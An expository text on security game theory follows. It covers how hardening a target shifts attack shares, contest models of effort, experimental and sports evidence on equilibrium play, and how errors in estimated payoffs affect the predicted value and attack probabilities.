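Many games that are not zero-sum have the same equilibria as a game that is. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, does not change the equilibria. A game in which the attacker gains 5 when the defender loses 10 can therefore be analysed as zero-sum, if the same ratio holds in every cell of the payoff table.

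We can also add to the damage an amount that depends only on which target is attacked, without changing the attack shares. If bad publicity adds 50 to the defender's loss from any attack on target 1, whether or not the guard stops it, the defender's expected loss rises, but the best place for the guard to stand stays the same. Similarly, adding to the attacker's payoffs an amount that depends only on where the guard stands does not change which target the attacker prefers.

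In *Strategically zero-sum games*, Moulin and Vial (1978) study games that are equivalent to zero-sum games in this sense. They show that these are exactly the games in which no correlation scheme from a large set can improve on a fully mixed equilibrium. In a correlation scheme, a mediator might use a single lottery to recommend an action to each player, as a traffic light does for drivers at a crossroads.

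With one guard and three or more targets, the game is strategically zero-sum if and only if the damage the guard prevents is the same multiple of the guard effect at every target. The attacker and defender can otherwise value the targets quite differently. If hardening also leaves that multiple unchanged, the earlier results for locks and guards still hold for the attack shares.

With only two targets, every game whose sole equilibrium is fully mixed is strategically zero-sum, including those where only the gain or only the damage at target 1 fell. Lowering the attacker's gain from 10 to 4 has the same effect on both players' probabilities as deducting a fixed 4.5 from the attacker's payoff for each attack on target 1 in the original zero-sum game. Lowering the damage from 10 to 4 has the same effect as transferring 3 from the attacker to the defender whenever the guard stands at target 2.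 A game can therefore be strategically zero-sum both before and after a change, even though the change does not affect the players' probabilities as it would in the original zero-sum game.

These adjustments are harmless only if players follow their equilibrium strategies. Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that equivalent games can have the same equilibrium but different outcomes under cautious play. For example, suppose the attacker gains an extra 6 whenever the guard is at target 2. The equilibrium probabilities stay the same, but a cautious attacker would now always attack target 2, because this guarantees 6, more than any other choice.

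### Total effort

So far, the attacker has had a fixed number of attacks to divide among targets. To find out whether hardening makes the attacker try harder overall, we need a model in which effort reduces the attacker's payoff. Such a game is usually not zero-sum, because the defender does not gain what the attacker loses through effort.

Economists call this type of model a contest. Gordon Tullock introduced the standard version in 1980, with a court case as one of his examples. Suppose the attacker spends x and the defender spends y, and the attack succeeds with probability

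x/(x + ky).

The number k measures how hardened the target is. If k is 2, each unit of the defender's effort offsets two units of the attacker's. If an attack succeeds, the attacker gains V and the defender loses V.

Each player spends until one more unit of effort is worth exactly what it costs. For the attacker, this means that

Vky/(x + ky)² = 1,

and for the defender, that

Vkx/(x + ky)² = 1.

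The two conditions together require x and y to be equal, whatever the value of k. Substituting x for y gives

x = y = Vk/(1 + k)².

The attack then succeeds with probability 1/(1 + k). The table shows the results when V is 100.

| Hardness k | Effort of each player | Probability of success | Attacker's net gain | Defender's loss, including effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 16 | 80% | 64 | 96 |
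| 1/2 | 22.2 | 67% | 44.4 | 88.9 |
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 75 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 33% | 11.1 | 55.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 20% | 4 | 36 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 1 | 19 |

Hardening raises the attacker's effort as long as the attacker is more likely to win than to lose, and lowers it after that. When the target is soft, a little effort is enough to win, so more adds little. As the target becomes harder, the outcome becomes less certain, so extra effort matters more. Once the attacker is likely to lose, further hardening makes extra effort less productive.

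The defender's total loss falls with each row of the table, so an increase in the attacker's effort is not a sign that the hardening has failed.

The rise and fall of effort depends on the formula for the probability of success. In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, Sorokin and Matros (2026) point out that in Tullock's contests, extra effort by the leading side always makes the trailing side's effort less effective, which they call suppression. They propose a different formula that also allows the opposite, which they call empowerment. In a patent race, for example, a trailing firm may be able to copy the leader's discoveries, so the leader's extra research makes the trailing firm's research more productive. Sorokin and Matros do not model hardening, but if a trailing attacker could learn from the defender's efforts in this way, stronger defences might lead the attacker to make more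 effort where the standard contest predicts less.

### The option of not attacking

Suppose the attacker in the two-target game can also stay away and earn 3.5 elsewhere, without causing the defender any loss. This is another harmless departure from zero-sum, because the defender's loss when nobody attacks is the same wherever the guard stands. The attacker keeps attacking as long as the expected gain from an attack exceeds 3.5.

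As a better lock lowers target 1's unguarded payoff from 10 to 5.6, target 1's share of the attacks rises from 0.286 to 0.417. When the payoff falls below 5.6, the attacker's expected gain drops below 3.5 and the attacker gives up on both targets.

With many attackers, the number of attacks can fall gradually. Suppose 100 potential attackers have alternatives worth between 0 and 6, spread evenly. Initially 71 of them attack, and about 20 of those choose target 1. If the lock lowers target 1's unguarded payoff to 4, the expected gain from an attack falls to 3, so only 50 attack. But half of those choose target 1, so attacks on it rise from about 20 to 25 even though the total falls by almost a third.

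In the contest for a prize of 100, the attacker always makes a positive net gain and so never gives up. This changes if an attack requires preparation that costs 4 and that the defender cannot see. When hardening raises k to 4, the attacker's net gain before preparation falls to 4, which only just covers this cost. Beyond that point, the attacker attacks only some of the time, with probability 4/k. If the attacker never attacked, the defender would stop spending and attacking would become profitable again. When k is 8, the attacker attacks half the time, and each attack still involves an effort of 16 and succeeds one time in five. Further hardening therefore makes attacks less frequent, but not weaker or less likely to succeed.

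The standard contest also assumes that the slightest effort defeats an undefended target. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) analyses an alternative that Hirshleifer proposed in 1989, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' forces rather than their ratio. The first unit of effort then has only a limited effect, so it may not be worthwhile for a side with little to gain, whatever the opponent does.

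Ewerhart proves that this contest has exactly one equilibrium, which takes one of four forms. In "peace", neither side commits any forces, and in "submission", only the stronger side does. In "insurgency", the stronger side commits a fixed amount, while the weaker side usually randomises between staying inactive and attacking with a larger force than its opponent's. In "war", both sides randomise. The weaker side stays inactive with positive probability in all four.

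In Ewerhart's model, halving a side's effectiveness in combat has the same effect on its decision to fight as halving the value of winning. If hardening reduces an attacker's effectiveness far enough, the attacker does best by staying inactive, whatever the defender does. An attacker that remains more effective than that may still attack occasionally, so a quiet period would not show that it had given up.

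## Whether people play as the principle predicts

The predictions so far assume that both players follow equilibrium strategies. This is easiest to check in the laboratory, where experimenters can set the payoffs, change one of them and count the players' choices.

### Matching Pennies with one payoff changed

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had students play a version of Matching Pennies once for money, with 25 students in each role. The payoffs are in cents, with the row player's first.

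| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In two further versions, Goeree and Holt changed only the row player's payoff for Top and Left, from 80 to 320 in one and to 44 in the other. In equilibrium, changing one player's payoffs affects only the opponent's probabilities, so the row player should choose Top half the time in all three versions.

| Row player's payoff for Top and Left | Top, equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, equilibrium | Left, observed |
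|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The row players moved almost entirely to one option when its payoff rose, and away from it when its payoff fell. The column players, whose own payoffs had not changed, played fairly close to equilibrium.

In both cases, most row players picked the better option against the opponents they faced. With a payoff of 320, and 16 per cent of column players choosing Left, Top was worth about 85 cents on average and Bottom about 74. With a payoff of 44, Bottom was worth 48 cents and Top 43. The column players gave them this advantage by not adjusting quite far enough.

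This experiment does not directly test the principle for zero-sum games. In the first version, the two payoffs in each cell sum to 120, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. Raising one payoff to 320 breaks this equivalence, because the column player does not lose what the row player gains. In a zero-sum game, both players would have to change their probabilities to stay in equilibrium.

In a zero-sum game, hardening a target lowers both the attacker's gain and the defender's loss, and in equilibrium only the defender's smaller loss changes the share of attacks on that target. If attackers behave like Goeree and Holt's row players, their smaller gain will tend to reduce that share. If they also respond to their opponent's payoffs, as the column players did, the defender's smaller loss will still tend to increase it. The net effect depends on which response is larger.

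### Quantal response equilibrium

In an ordinary equilibrium, a player never uses an option whose expected payoff is even slightly lower than another's. In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium, in which players sometimes choose worse options but choose better ones more often. The probability of choosing an option rises smoothly with its expected payoff.

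The most common version uses the logit formula. If one option has an expected payoff d higher than another, the odds that the player chooses it over the other are e^(λd) to 1, where e is about 2.718. The number λ measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. When λ is 0, the player chooses every option equally often, regardless of payoffs. As λ grows, the player's choices approach best responses.

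A player's expected payoffs depend on what the opponent does, and the opponent makes mistakes too. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's probabilities follow from the logit formula, given the opponent's probabilities.

We can work this out for the version of Goeree and Holt's game with a payoff of 320. Let p be the probability of Top and q the probability of Left. Top's advantage over Bottom for the row player is

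320q + 40(1 − q) − 40q − 80(1 − q) = 320q − 40 cents,

and Left's advantage over Right for the column player is

40p + 80(1 − p) − 80p − 40(1 − p) = 40 − 80p cents.

Suppose λ is 0.05 for both players, so an advantage of 20 cents gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the better option. In the ordinary equilibrium, where p is 1/2 and q is 1/8, neither player has an advantage from choosing one option over the other. But a player who follows the logit formula and sees no advantage chooses each option half the time, so the column player would choose Left with probability 1/2, not 1/8. The column player will choose Left less than half the time only if Right pays more, which requires the row player to choose Top more than half the time.

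The probabilities are consistent when p, the probability of Top, is about 0.82 and q, the probability of Left, is about 0.22. Top then pays an average of 30 cents more than Bottom, which gives odds of 4.5 to 1, so the row player chooses Top 82 per cent of the time. Right pays an average of 25 cents more than Left, so the column player chooses Left 22 per cent of the time. The row player's own payoff therefore affects that player's choices, as it did in the laboratory.

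With a payoff of 44 and the same λ, the theory predicts that the row player chooses Top 36 per cent of the time and the column player chooses Left 64 per cent of the time. It gets the direction of both changes right but underestimates the row players' reaction. With a payoff of 320, the predicted share of Top does not rise much above 85 per cent for any value of λ, whereas 96 per cent of the students chose it.

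The logit formula also implies that multiplying all the payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so larger stakes should bring play closer to the ordinary equilibrium. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) tested this prediction in asymmetric games and found little support for it. A version of the theory that lets players differ fitted the data significantly better. A value of λ estimated at one level of stakes may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour at another.

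In *M Equilibrium*, Goeree and Philippos Louis (2018) offer an alternative with no λ to estimate. Their theory requires only that players choose options with higher expected payoffs more often, and that players' beliefs about the opponent, even if wrong, rank the options in the right order. It predicts a region instead of a single pair of probabilities. In the game with a payoff of 320, the region covers any probability of Top above 1/2 and any probability of Left between 1/8 and 1/2, which includes the observed 96 and 16 per cent. In the game with a payoff of 44, the observed 8 and 80 per cent also fall inside the predicted region.

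### Hardening a target when players make mistakes

Quantal response equilibrium also applies to zero-sum games, so we can return to the two-target game and the lock that cuts target 1's unguarded payoff from 10 to 4. The table gives the share of attacks on target 1 before and after the defender fits the lock, when both players have the same λ.

| Sensitivity λ | Attack share before the lock | Attack share after the lock |
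|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (ordinary equilibrium) | 0.286 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.437 |
| 1 | 0.322 | 0.396 |
| 0.5 | 0.372 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 | 0.464 | 0.415 |

If the players respond strongly to payoffs, the lock still raises the attack share, though by less than in the ordinary equilibrium. When they respond less strongly (λ = 0.5), the lock has almost no effect, and when they respond even less (λ = 0.2), the attack share falls, as common sense suggests.

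The direction changes because a less sensitive defender moves the guard less. When λ is 0.2, the probability of guarding target 1 falls from 0.62 to 0.47, while in the ordinary equilibrium it falls from 0.57 to 0.25. Before the lock, target 1 is worth 0.7 less to the attacker than target 2. Afterwards it is worth 1.7 less, because the guard has not moved far enough to make up for the lower payoff. The attacker therefore has more reason to avoid target 1.

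In this example, M equilibrium does not predict whether the attack share rises or falls, because it allows any share above 2/7 before the lock and any share below 1/2 after it.

### Laboratory tests of zero-sum games

Holt and Palfrey ran the most direct laboratory test, an experiment using their game of two attacks and two defences. If the first attack improves by the same amount against both defences, ordinary equilibrium predicts that its share of attacks will not change, while quantal response equilibrium predicts that attackers will use it more. They found that ordinary equilibrium badly mispredicted how choices responded to changes in an attack's effectiveness, while quantal response equilibrium correctly predicted the direction of the responses.

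This experiment is stronger evidence against the principle than Goeree and Holt's, because its game was zero-sum and the experimenters changed how effective an attack was. But its subjects were not experienced attackers, and they were given written payoffs.

Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, compared five theories on 12 games whose only equilibrium is fully mixed. Six of the games were constant-sum (the two players' payoffs add up to the same number in every cell). Twelve separate groups of subjects played each constant-sum game, and six groups played each of the others. Nash equilibrium fitted the choices worst. Selten and Chmura ranked quantal response equilibrium only just above it, but Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) corrected errors in the calculations and found that quantal response equilibrium did about as well as the other three theories.

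People may also fail to play an equilibrium strategy because they lose nothing by ignoring it when their opponent plays one. In *Man versus Nash*, Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011) had people play two games against a computer that followed its own equilibrium strategy. Only a minority of people played theirs. A larger share chose their options about equally often in the zero-sum game, and a larger share chose the cautious strategy in the other game, which was unprofitable in Harsanyi's sense.

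A human opponent who noticed the imbalance could have exploited it. Laboratory games may simply end before players learn to punish each other's mistakes.

### Professional tennis serves

Walker and Wooders argue in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001) that a subject can learn the rules of an experimental game in minutes without learning to play it well, just as a newcomer to poker can. They therefore studied professional tennis players, who had spent years practising a game that rewards unpredictability.

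A server aims most first serves at one side of the service court or the other, and the receiver has to guess which. The server is more likely to win the point if the receiver guesses wrong. As in the earlier tennis example, each point is a two-by-two constant-sum game. The payoffs are the server's chances of winning the point. Nobody observes these chances, and they vary with the server, the receiver and the side of the court the serve comes from.

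An observer also cannot see what the receiver guessed, but can still test the theory without this information. In equilibrium, a server who uses both directions should win equally often with each.

Walker and Wooders recorded 3,026 first serves from ten tennis matches between top male players, eight of them tournament finals. They treated each match as four separate games, one for each server on each side of the court. Servers won 64 per cent of points after serving left and 65 per cent after serving right. In only one of the 40 games did the two win rates differ significantly at the 5 per cent level, though about two would be expected by chance. In that game Pete Sampras, serving to Andre Agassi in 1995, won 61 per cent of points when he served left and 85 per cent when he served right.

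They then applied the same test to a laboratory card game by Barry O'Neill, in which 50 subjects played 105 rounds each. Ten of the 50 had win rates that differed significantly between their options, while chance alone would be expected to produce two or three.

Equilibrium also requires each serve to be independent of the one before, so that the receiver cannot predict it. Walker and Wooders found that the tennis players changed direction too often for their serves to be independent. People in psychology experiments do the same when they try to produce random sequences, and O'Neill's subjects did it more than the tennis players.

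Ten matches may be too few to reveal modest departures from equilibrium. Walker and Wooders calculated that the test would have had a 0.58 probability of detecting receivers who covered one side half the time when equilibrium required two thirds. *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) used a much larger sample of 465,262 serves from 3,172 professional matches, recorded by the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye. The table shows how often servers won the point after a first serve.

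| First serves | Won after serving left | Won after serving right |
|---|---|---|
| Men, from the right side of the court | 65.0% | 64.7% |
| Men, from the left side | 63.9% | 63.8% |
| Women, from the right side | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| Women, from the left side | 56.6% | 56.0% |

Averages like these could hide differences in particular matches that cancel out, so Gauriot and colleagues tested whether win rates were equal within every match at once. Their test includes a random draw, so they ran it 10,000 times on the same data to see whether the result depended on the draw. For men's first serves, it rejected equal win rates at the 5 per cent level in only one run. It did so in 45 per cent of runs for women's first serves, 16 per cent for women's second serves, and all runs for O'Neill's subjects.

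The difference between men and women disappears among the best players. Gauriot and colleagues divided the matches by the receiver's rank, because the receiver's guesses determine whether the server's win rates are equal. In women's matches, win rates were consistent with equilibrium when the receiver was in the upper half of the ranking, but the test decisively rejected equilibrium when she was in the lower half. Men's results fitted equilibrium in both halves.

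Gauriot and colleagues suggest that the faster serve in men's tennis explains this. Opponents can easily exploit a man who guesses badly, so he may never reach the tournaments in the sample. A woman with the same weakness can make up for it later in the rally.

Both men and women still changed the direction of their serves too often. For players who serve equally to each side overall, the estimates imply that men follow a serve to the right with another to the right 42 per cent of the time, and women 34 per cent. Higher-ranked men were less predictable, but rank made no difference among women.

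### The case against equilibrium in tennis

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* disputes these conclusions. It treats the whole service game, in which a player needs at least four points and a lead of two to win, as a single contest. It also counts serves aimed at the receiver's body as a third option and allows a player's success to depend on the directions of the two previous serves. For example, a server may hit a shot better after practising it on the last point, so changing or repeating direction need not be a mistake.

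Small advantages on each point add up over a service game. A server who wins half the points wins half the service games, but one who wins 55 per cent of points wins 62 per cent of games. Tests based on service games can therefore detect differences too small to see in individual points.

With this method, the prediction of equal win rates fails for most of the elite players studied. The best serving strategy against Novak Djokovic's estimated behaviour would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game from 71 to 91.5 per cent, assuming Djokovic did not react. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* does not recommend this strategy, because it picks one direction in each situation and a receiver would eventually learn it.

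The two sets of results can be reconciled. Receivers may come close enough to equilibrium that servers win about equally often in each direction on average, while servers still miss gains that depend on the score and on recent serves. A security model that predicts average attack shares requires only that win rates be about equal on average.

### What happens when payoffs change

Equal win rates are evidence that players are in equilibrium at the payoffs they face. The principle is about how players' choices change when payoffs change, and neither Walker and Wooders nor Gauriot and colleagues observed a change in payoffs. If players reached equilibrium at every set of payoffs, they would respond as the principle predicts. But players who have learned the right probabilities over many years may take a long time to learn new ones.

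The tennis evidence also bears mainly on the defender's behaviour. The server corresponds to the attacker and the receiver to the defender. Whether the server wins equally often when serving left and right depends on the receiver's probabilities, so equal win rates support the prediction about how often the defender guards each target. The attack shares correspond to the server's probabilities. Testing those would require knowing how often the receiver wins after guessing left and after guessing right, but nobody records the guesses.

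American football offers a field test of how teams respond to a change in payoffs. The attacking team chooses between running with the ball and passing it, and the defending team prepares for one or the other. Passing usually becomes less effective when a weaker substitute replaces an injured quarterback. McGarrity and Linnen (2010), in *Pass or Run*, compare two predictions. If the defending team does not react, the attacking team should pass less. In their equilibrium model, the defending team prepares for the run more often, and the attacking team passes as often as before.

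Research on American football found that teams kept the same mix of runs and passes, as the equilibrium model predicts. By contrast, the students in Goeree and Holt's experiment abandoned an option as soon as it paid less.

In a zero-sum game, the attacking football team's mix stays the same only if the substitute is worse by the same amount whether or not the defending team expects a pass, like a fixed reduction in the payoff from attacking a target. If the substitute struggled mainly when the defending team expected a pass, the attacking team would pass less in equilibrium. The mix would also stay the same if coaches simply kept to their usual plan, so the football result is convincing only if defending teams did prepare for the run more often.

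Other evidence from professional sport is less favourable. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, studied the choice of pitch in baseball and the choice between running and passing in football. They found that passes brought better results than runs, although the two should do equally well in equilibrium, and that teams switched between them too often. Teams may therefore start with the wrong mix and still keep it when the quarterback changes.

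### Hijackers and airport screening

Unlike tennis players, real attackers may choose a target only once, know little about its defences and have the option of doing something else entirely. Terrorists' response to airport screening is a famous case of what attackers do after a target is hardened. American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and other countries followed. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988.

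Enders and Sandler found that hijackings fell after screening began, while other kinds of hostage-taking and assassinations rose. The share of hostage-taking that involved aircraft must therefore have fallen, so attackers moved away from the hardened target, as common sense predicts. Enders and Sandler found a similar pattern when the United States fortified its embassies, with attacks on American interests falling but assassinations rising.

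Whether this counts against the equilibrium prediction depends on what the guards did, which Enders and Sandler did not measure. The United States had put armed marshals on many flights from 1970 and wound down the programme by 1974, once screening was in place. Some guards therefore left the hardened target, but the end of the programme does not show that they were moved to embassies or to businesses whose executives might be kidnapped.

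Metal detectors may also have been too large an improvement for the prediction to apply. Hardening a target raises its share of attacks only while it remains worth attacking, and planes probably stopped being worth attacking for many would-be hijackers once they could no longer bring a gun on board. Attackers could also see the screening. The case is good evidence that terrorists switch between methods, but weak evidence about how they respond when a defender makes a modest improvement and then redeploys its guards.

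### Displacement of ordinary crime

Criminologists call it displacement when crime moves elsewhere after a preventive measure, and diffusion of benefits when crime also falls in places the measure did not cover. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier in a particular setting, such as better locks, lighting and cameras. The evaluations contained 574 observations of what happened to other places, times, targets or types of crime. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of them and diffusion in 27 per cent. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the reduction at the protected place.

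The review does not record whether police moved patrols away from the protected places. In many of these schemes, a landlord or a shop paid for the improvement and had no say in where the police went, so the patrols may well have stayed where they were. In the two-target game with a fixed guard, even a slight hardening sends every attack to the other target, but the crime data show far less movement.

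The model leaves out several things that could explain the difference. A burglar who finds a locked door may go home instead of crossing town, so total effort falls. Offenders may also avoid the whole street because they don't know which houses have the new locks. This would produce the diffusion of benefits that Guerette and Bowers found.

In a second review, Bowers and colleagues (2011) examined 44 evaluations of policing aimed at small, high-crime areas and pooled the results of 16. Nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. But the preventive measure was the police, so guards moved towards the target instead of away from it. This differs from fitting a lock because, in the security model, extra guards don't change each target's share of attacks as long as the attacker still chooses among the same targets.

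## When the payoffs are only estimated

The predictions so far assume exact payoffs. In practice, payoffs are estimated from attack records, tests or expert judgement, all of which contain errors. The effect of these errors depends on who makes them. An outside analyst's errors make the forecast less accurate but don't change how the players behave, as long as the players know the true payoffs. If the players are also working from estimates, errors in their estimates change what they do.

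### The value is stable and the probabilities are not

An analyst who knows every payoff in a zero-sum game to within some margin also knows the game's value to within that margin. Let v be the true value and e the largest error in any cell. The attacker has a mix that guarantees an expected payoff of at least v in the true table. Each payoff in the estimated table is at most e lower, and an expected payoff is an average of the table's payoffs, so the same mix guarantees at least v − e in the estimated table. Likewise, the defender's optimal mix for the true table holds the attacker to at most v + e in the estimated one. The estimated value must lie between v − e and v + e.

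The proof works only for zero-sum games. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) gives a counterexample for other games, using a broader kind of equilibrium in which the players' choices may be correlated. It shows that the equilibrium payoffs can change by more than any fixed multiple of the payoff error.

This guarantee does not extend to the probabilities, even in zero-sum games, as the earlier example with nearly equal payoffs showed. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010) calls a game stable if every equilibrium of a slightly altered version lies close to an equilibrium of the original. It argues that predictions of behaviour are meaningless in a game that is not stable.

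### Two attacks with measured success rates

Suppose an attacker can use either of two types of attack, and the defender can guard against only one at a time. If an attack succeeds, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 1, so each payoff is a success rate.

| | Guard against type 1 | Guard against type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack of type 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Attack of type 2 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The guard effects are 0.10 and 0.20. Attack shares are inversely proportional to guard effects, so type 1's share is 2/3. The defender guards against type 1 with probability 5/6, and the value of the game is 0.317.

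Suppose these rates come from 200 trials per cell. A success rate r measured over n trials has a standard error, or typical error, of √(r(1 − r)/n). For type 1 this is 0.035 unguarded and 0.032 guarded. The guard effect is the difference between these two independently measured rates, so its standard error is √(0.035² + 0.032²), or 0.047. Its 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.01 to 0.19. If type 2's true guard effect is 0.20, type 1's share would be 0.51 at the top of this interval and at least 0.97 at the bottom.

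Most of that range remains even if three of the four rates are exactly right. The 95 per cent interval for type 1's guarded rate alone runs from 0.24 to 0.36.

| Type 1's guarded rate | Attack share of type 1 | Probability of guarding against type 1 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.289 |
| 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.302 |
| 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.317 |
| 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.335 |
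| Just below 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.350 |
| 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.360 |

The attacker's share of type 1 attacks jumps from 0.80 to 1 when type 1's success rate against a prepared defender passes 0.35, which is type 2's success rate against an unprepared one. Above that point, the attacker does better by using only type 1. The value of the game does not jump there. With 200 trials per cell, the estimates of these two rates would be in the wrong order about one time in seven, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the attacker never uses type 2.

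In this example, the value is easier to estimate than any single payoff. A small error in one cell changes the value by that error times the probability that play reaches the cell. The four probabilities add up to 1, so the error in the value is a weighted average of the cell errors, which partly cancel. The value's standard error is about 0.02, compared with 0.025 for the most precisely measured rate and roughly 0.12 for the share.

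### A hardening too small to measure

Suppose the defender hardens the system against type 1 attacks, cutting their unguarded success rate from 0.40 to 0.36. The guard effect falls from 0.10 to 0.06, so type 1's share of attacks should rise from 0.67 to 0.77.

An analyst who tests the hardened system with another 200 trials would have trouble confirming any change. The measured difference between the two unguarded rates has a standard error of 0.048, larger than the true difference of 0.04. In about one comparison in five, the hardened system would appear easier to attack than the old one.

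The predicted direction also depends on how the guarded rate changed. If it fell by more than the unguarded rate, the guard effect grew and type 1's share should fall. The analyst therefore has to measure both rates before and after the change, and the estimated change in the guard effect has a standard error of 0.067. If the guarded rate actually stayed at 0.30, the guard effect would still appear to have grown in 27 per cent of such comparisons, and the analyst would predict the wrong direction. For an 80 per cent chance that the 95 per cent interval for the change in the guard effect excludes zero, the analyst would need about 4,400 trials for each of the four rates.

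All this work would detect a hardening that lowers the value from 0.317 to 0.312. The improvements whose effect on attack shares is hardest to predict may hardly matter to the defender. But a lock and a guard that improve by similar amounts can both help the defender a lot and still leave the guard effect almost unchanged.

### Good strategies and good forecasts

Someone who wants to play the game well has less to worry about. Take the mix that is optimal for the attacker in the estimated table. It guarantees at least v − e there, and the true payoffs are at most e lower, so it guarantees at least v − 2e in the true game. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, turn this kind of argument into a number of trials. If an analyst samples every cell of an m-by-n table

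8 ln(2mn/δ)/ε²

times, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimated equilibrium is one from which neither player could gain more than ε by switching in the true game. The formula allows for noise with a standard deviation of about 1. Success-or-failure outcomes vary less and need only a quarter as many trials, or about 4,060 per cell for an ε of 0.05 and a δ of 0.05 in a two-by-two game.

But a pair of strategies can pass this test and still be a poor forecast. If the defender in the example keeps guarding against type 1 with probability 5/6, the attacker gains nothing by switching, whatever the attack share. If the attacker always uses type 1, the defender could gain only 0.017 by always guarding against it. The defender could gain no more than that at any attack share from 0.60 to 1. So an analyst who finds an equilibrium accurate to 0.017 can give both players excellent advice but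 has very little idea how often the attacker will use type 1.

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem with Instance-dependent Guarantee*, separately define two kinds of accuracy: how close a strategy is to an equilibrium strategy, and how little payoff it gives up compared with one. They point out that closeness implies a small loss, but not the reverse.

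Jiang and Zhang's algorithm first looks for the support of an equilibrium, then solves the game on that support. To test whether an option belongs in the support, it removes the option from the estimated game and checks whether the value changes. This test uses the value's stability well, but it can still require a lot of data. Removing type 2 from the example lowers the value to the attacker by only 0.017, which is less than the value's standard error with 200 trials per cell. The number of samples needed therefore depends on how clearly the support stands out. It also grows in proportion to 1/ε rather than the usual 1/ε², but ε here limits the bias of the estimated strategies. Guaranteeing that a single estimate will probably perform well takes several runs.

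Errors in the two players' strategies also do surprisingly little to the payoff that results. In a two-by-two game with true equilibrium probabilities p and q, players who use p′ and q′ instead produce an expected payoff of

v − D(p′ − p)(q′ − q),

where D is the same sum of differences as in the earlier formulas. The errors matter only when multiplied together. With D at 0.30, if both probabilities are off by 0.1, the payoff is off by 0.003.

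This is why Maiti and colleagues find that some goals need far less data than others. In many two-by-two games, finding a pair of strategies whose payoff is within ε of the game's value takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε. Finding a pair from which neither player could gain more than ε by switching strategies can take a number proportional to 1/ε². An analyst must also determine whether the equilibrium is mixed, which takes roughly 1/Δ² samples, where Δ is the smallest gap between two payoffs in the same row or column. In the example, Δ is 0.05, so this step takes about 400 samples per cell, up to a constant factor.

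Methods that learn during play give similar guarantees. Xiang, Wang and Cai (2026), in *Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games*, consider two players who see a noisy payoff only for the pair of options they just used, as two competing hotels might when setting prices. The error in the estimated value shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve it. This result requires a condition that excludes games where a tiny change in payoffs would alter the support. Their main theorem shows only that the estimated strategies eventually approach the set of equilibria. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) has one learner choose for both players and measures success by the duality gap, the total the two players could gain by switching. A small average gap ensures that the averaged strategies perform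 well, but as the example shows, it need not determine an attack share.

### Games estimated from simulations

Analysts often cannot write down a payoff table directly and must build one from simulations. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) surveys this approach. The analyst picks some strategies for each player, simulates every combination many times, and enters the average results in a table called the empirical game. After solving it, the analyst may add strategies and run more simulations.

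*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) gives algorithms that estimate all the payoffs to within a chosen margin with high probability. Every equilibrium of the true game is then an approximate equilibrium of the empirical game, which uses the estimated payoffs. Every approximate equilibrium of the empirical game is also an approximate equilibrium of the true one, with a somewhat larger margin. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) extends the reasoning to "well-behaved" properties, which change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in payoffs. The value of a zero-sum game is well-behaved in this sense, but an attack share is not, because a small change in payoffs can make it jump.

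An empirical game can also mislead because it leaves strategies out, and running more simulations of the included strategies doesn't correct this. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study procedures that start from a few strategies and repeatedly add a best response to the current solution. They prove that if such a procedure chooses what to respond to using only the payoffs among the strategies it already has, there are games in which it either never reaches an equilibrium or does so only after adding every strategy. Their own method measures how much a full set of opponents could gain against the best available mix, and adds the strategy that reduces this amount most. Leaving out a single option can reverse the predicted direction of change in attack shares, as in the earlier example where target 3 came into play.

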